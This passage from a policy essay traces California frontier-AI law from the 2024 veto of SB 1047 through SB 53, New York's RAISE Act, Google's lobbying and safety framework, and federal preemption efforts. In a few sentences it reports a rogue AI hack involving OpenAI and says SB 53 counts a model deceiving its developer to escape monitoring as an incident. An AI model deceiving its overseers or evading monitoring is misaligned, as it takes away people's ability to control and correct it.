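Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. His main objection in the veto message was that the bill regulated models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks (Newsom, 2024). He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security." He also thought the bill was too broad, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted the law to consider whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

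Those criteria suit a system that screens job applicants or approves loans, but they are less suited to the harms SB 1047 addresses, because a person who wants to build a biological weapon will not first put the model into a setting the state classifies as high-risk. Mowshowitz argued similarly in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once a developer has built an unsafe system, the state has no practical way to enforce limits on how people use it.

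Newsom's point about smaller models is harder to dismiss, since the Assembly privacy committee had also warned that the $100 million threshold might one day exclude dangerous models that had become cheap to train. But that is a better argument for broadening the bill than for vetoing it, because the veto left large models uncovered as well.

Newsom and Google shared a general concern that the bill could hold back innovation. Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, though he did not predict that any would leave. Like the trade associations, he was also interested in how people use AI, but it is unclear whether Google made that argument in its letter.

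Newsom disagreed with much of the industry about the role of the states. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence and science. He rejected the claim, close to OpenAI's main argument, that California had no part in regulating the technology's national security implications. He also wrote that safety protocols must be adopted and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences.

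There is no public evidence that Google's letter influenced the veto. Google wrote to lawmakers, and Newsom named no company in his veto message. The Markup reported that he had expressed similar worries at an AI symposium in May, probably before Google wrote, warning of the danger if "we over indulge and chase a shiny object." By September, OpenAI had also sent him a copy of its letter, and members of Congress and the business coalition had asked him directly for a veto. Any of them might have persuaded him, or he might have decided independently.

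In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for public oversight of large corporations. He complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these criticisms while the Legislature could still amend it. He rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, blamed the influence of the "deep pocketed tech industry," but she did not name Google or offer evidence about any particular company.

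Wiener welcomed Newsom's agreement that the risks were real and that California should help reduce them. He said he would work with the experts the governor was convening. The Legislature had until November 30 to override the veto, but did not do so.

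## State and federal rules since the veto

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, led the group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener based much of a second bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

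### The working group's report

The working group called its approach "trust but verify." It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and testing, that outside experts be able to check those claims, that governments collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It did not endorse any particular bill.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the problem behind this approach. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public may face serious risks without protection. Rules that make companies disclose what they know give later legislators better evidence. Cuéllar co-wrote the report, so it partly defends his own group's idea.

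The approach partly answers Lofgren's objection that the science was too young for SB 1047, because a company can describe its tests before experts agree on which tests are best. It does less to reduce the danger, since a company can be open about its safeguards even if they are weak.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 began as a smaller bill. On July 9, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener added its main duties, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. According to the United States Studies Centre, he has described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law.

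California's *SB 53* mainly requires large developers to write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom objected in 2024 to regulating models by their computing power, but he accepted that approach in SB 53, which imposes lighter duties than SB 1047.

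| | SB 1047 as passed in August 2024 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Had to reflect reasonable care | Developer chooses its own safeguards, but must publish and follow the plan |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remained | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
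| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for safety risks |

SB 53's fine is small for a company of Google's size, and far below the roughly $14 million that SB 1047 would have allowed in the earlier illustration. But the attorney general can seek the SB 53 fine without showing harm. Wiener had largely given up such pre-harm fines in August 2024. SB 53 applies them mainly to disclosure. The law firm Steptoe lists failing to publish a framework and failing to report an incident among the possible violations.

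SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks. This resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, except that SB 53 leaves out the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had accepted.

Wiener weakened the bill further before it passed. According to a 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and instead had to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the loss of safety and liability provisions to lobbying by the technology industry. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower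 Protections*, Winshell (2025) argued that the amendments left too few workers eligible for protection. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo had given the example of an employee reporting a release that skipped internal approval. Whether that employee would now be protected depends on their job.

Within a year, there was a hack involving OpenAI that SB 53 did not cover, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), which also reported that Wiener considered the narrower law a mistake. SB 53 counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify. SB 1047 might have required a report of the hack because its broader definition could include a model acting without a user's request, but a duty to report would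 not necessarily have prevented the hack.

SB 53 also deals with the argument about overlapping rules. It prevents cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard. OpenAI welcomed the law as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government," according to Tech Policy Press.

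### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The version legislators passed in June would have barred the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the agreed version dropped that ban. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, while California usually allows 15 days. Opponents of SB 1047 had warned about this kind of difference, and a company operating in both states will probably work to the shorter deadline. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too. So far, the three states' laws differ mainly in their details. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found that all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

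### Google's position after 2024

Google set out its view of state laws much more fully in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. In its submission (2025), Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws affecting frontier models. It called this "properly a federal prerogative" and warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development." Google repeated the request in a summary on its website.

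In the one widely quoted phrase of its 2024 letter, Google warned California that it might become a bad place to develop and deploy AI, appealing to the state's interest in keeping an industry. In 2025 Google told the federal government that states should not regulate frontier models at all, citing national security and the cost of fragmented rules. The two arguments are compatible, and each suits its audience, but the 2025 argument is much broader because it would apply even to a state law that was easy to comply with.

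The 2024 phrase left unclear whether Google objected to state regulation or to the duties themselves, but the submission suggests that it objected to both, at least by 2025. Google wanted federal agencies to develop the ability to test frontier models for biological, nuclear and cyber risks, but it described those evaluations as voluntary. It argued that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users," and that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models." The last remark came in a passage about foreign regulation, but Google worded it as a general principle. A federal law identical to SB 1047 would have conflicted with both positions.

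Google defended its view of liability by arguing, much as the California Chamber of Commerce had against SB 1047, that the original developer often knows little about how a customer uses a model. But Google accepted in the same document that whoever controls a step should be responsible for it, and the developer controls training and the decision to release.

The letter's position on disclosure was closer to what SB 53 later required. Google described model cards (short published summaries of a model's design and testing) and technical reports as an industry norm, but opposed mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or help attackers get around a model's protections. SB 53 lets developers redact such information.

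Google's position on SB 53 is less clear. When the bill was signed, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) listed Google among the companies that had warned against state legislation. In reactions collected by Tech Policy Press, Anthropic supported the bill and Meta called it "a positive step." The Chamber of Progress, which Google helps fund, opposed it. TechNet, to which Google belongs, opposed it unless amended. Google's view of the RAISE Act is also unclear.

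Google may try to influence a bill even when it takes no public position on it. Route Fifty's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025) reported that in 2024 the company spent more on lobbying in California than in the previous 20 years combined, partly to fight AI regulation. On a 2025 privacy bill, it took no public position but paid groups including the California Chamber of Commerce to influence legislators. The article doesn't show that Google did the same with SB 53.

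Google has tried to shape state laws as well as oppose them. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, September 2026) described how the company helped draft state rules on chatbots while seeking exemptions. Those laws mostly concern products and their users, whereas Google's 2025 request for preemption focused on frontier models.

### What Google has published under SB 53

SB 53's duties took effect on January 1, 2026. Google already had a safety framework, first published in May 2024 while the Legislature was considering SB 1047. The current version, 3.1, is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17.

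The framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release, though it may exempt small, low-risk releases. If a model has reached a critical level, an internal body must approve a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds for significant but less severe harm, stronger security against insiders, and a section on governance.

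Anthropic and OpenAI each published a separate document covering their legal obligations, and Anthropic kept its older safety policy as a voluntary one. Google does not appear to have published a separate document, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal assessment by a researcher at the research organisation GovAI. The researcher tentatively welcomed Google's use of a single document. If that document is Google's framework for the purposes of SB 53, as seems likely, California could fine Google for not following it.

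How much SB 53 would constrain Google depends on how Google words its own commitments. Google writes that it "may" involve outside experts and that it will "aim to" tell governments about some serious unmitigated risks. It may also count the weak safeguards of similar models as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether a careful developer would reason that way. SB 53 mainly lets the state check whether Google did what it said it would, which gives companies some reason to write cautiously.

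The GovAI researcher similarly criticized the governance section, a single paragraph that does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies, including Google DeepMind, had published fuller frameworks, but with "weak teeth," as American and European deadlines approached.

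Google also publishes reports on individual models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from October, is more than 90 pages long and covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, independent testing and the risk of losing control of the model. SB 53 requires a shorter kind of report when a developer releases a new frontier model. European rules also require documentation, so the report's detail can't be attributed to California's law alone.

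Google writes in its framework that some safeguards are most effective when "adopted by industry as a whole," because one careful developer cannot protect the public from the others. That reasoning favours common, binding requirements, whether from California or Congress.

### Attempts to displace state law

In May 2025, two months after Google asked for preemption, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried to revive the idea in the annual defence bill later that year but failed.

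The moratorium would have displaced state laws without creating federal safety duties, so it would have met Google's request to end the patchwork but not its request for a unified national framework. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill on evaluating advanced AI systems and collecting data on likely incidents (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and sought to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. It also called for a proposal for federal legislation.

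The order did not repeal SB 53. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has opposed each federal attempt at preemption since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that an order alone cannot do this, but a federal agency can sometimes displace state law if Congress has authorized it to regulate the subject. A court could also strike down a state law as unconstitutional, so the task force still creates legal risk for California.

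The most detailed attempt at a bargain came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would also require audits of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI twice a year. SB 53 requires no audits, and SB 1047 would have required one a year, so a national rule could be stricter for Google on audits than the state rules it replaced.

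House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress and will take over in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could still veto such a law. A federal law that overrides state rules and imposes few duties now looks harder to pass, while one that also imposes real duties would need support from both parties.

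Wiener's 2024 prediction that Congress would not act has held for more than two years. If states had waited for Congress instead of passing SB 53 and the laws that followed it, the United States would have had no frontier safety law of its own in 2026, and developers would have answered mainly to European rules. A single federal rule could still be the best arrangement, even if Congress is unlikely to pass one.

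### Has AI development left California?

In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), Newsom presented the law as good for the industry. At the time, SiliconANGLE reported that 32 of Forbes's top 50 AI companies were in or near Silicon Valley. Newsom had also counted 32 of the top 50 in California in his 2024 veto message. Both counts came before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show its effects. A count of headquarters would also miss a company that stayed in the state but opened its next laboratory in Texas.

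A better test would compare where developers hired researchers and built laboratories before and after January 2026, and whether Californians received new models later than other Americans. On September 30, 2026, Google said it would keep Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for the time being, and AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to safety. Because the restriction applied to the public as a whole, it does not support the prediction that state rules would keep models from Californians.

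Even good data on SB 53 would be weak evidence about the effects of SB 1047. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's shutdown duty, its ban on releasing dangerous models and its new liability for the harm they cause, which were the parts most likely to change where a company worked. If developers stay in California, that will count against the claim that any state law on frontier models drives them away, but they might still have left under SB 1047. If some leave, researchers will have to separate the law's effect from those of taxes, housing and electricity prices. The laws in New York and Illinois complicate the comparison further, since a developer that moved to either state would face similar rules.

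On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors working inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have since proposed a bill to slow AI development, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* described as setting "speed limits." Duties of this kind would cost developers more than publishing a framework does, and some would restore requirements Newsom vetoed in 2024.
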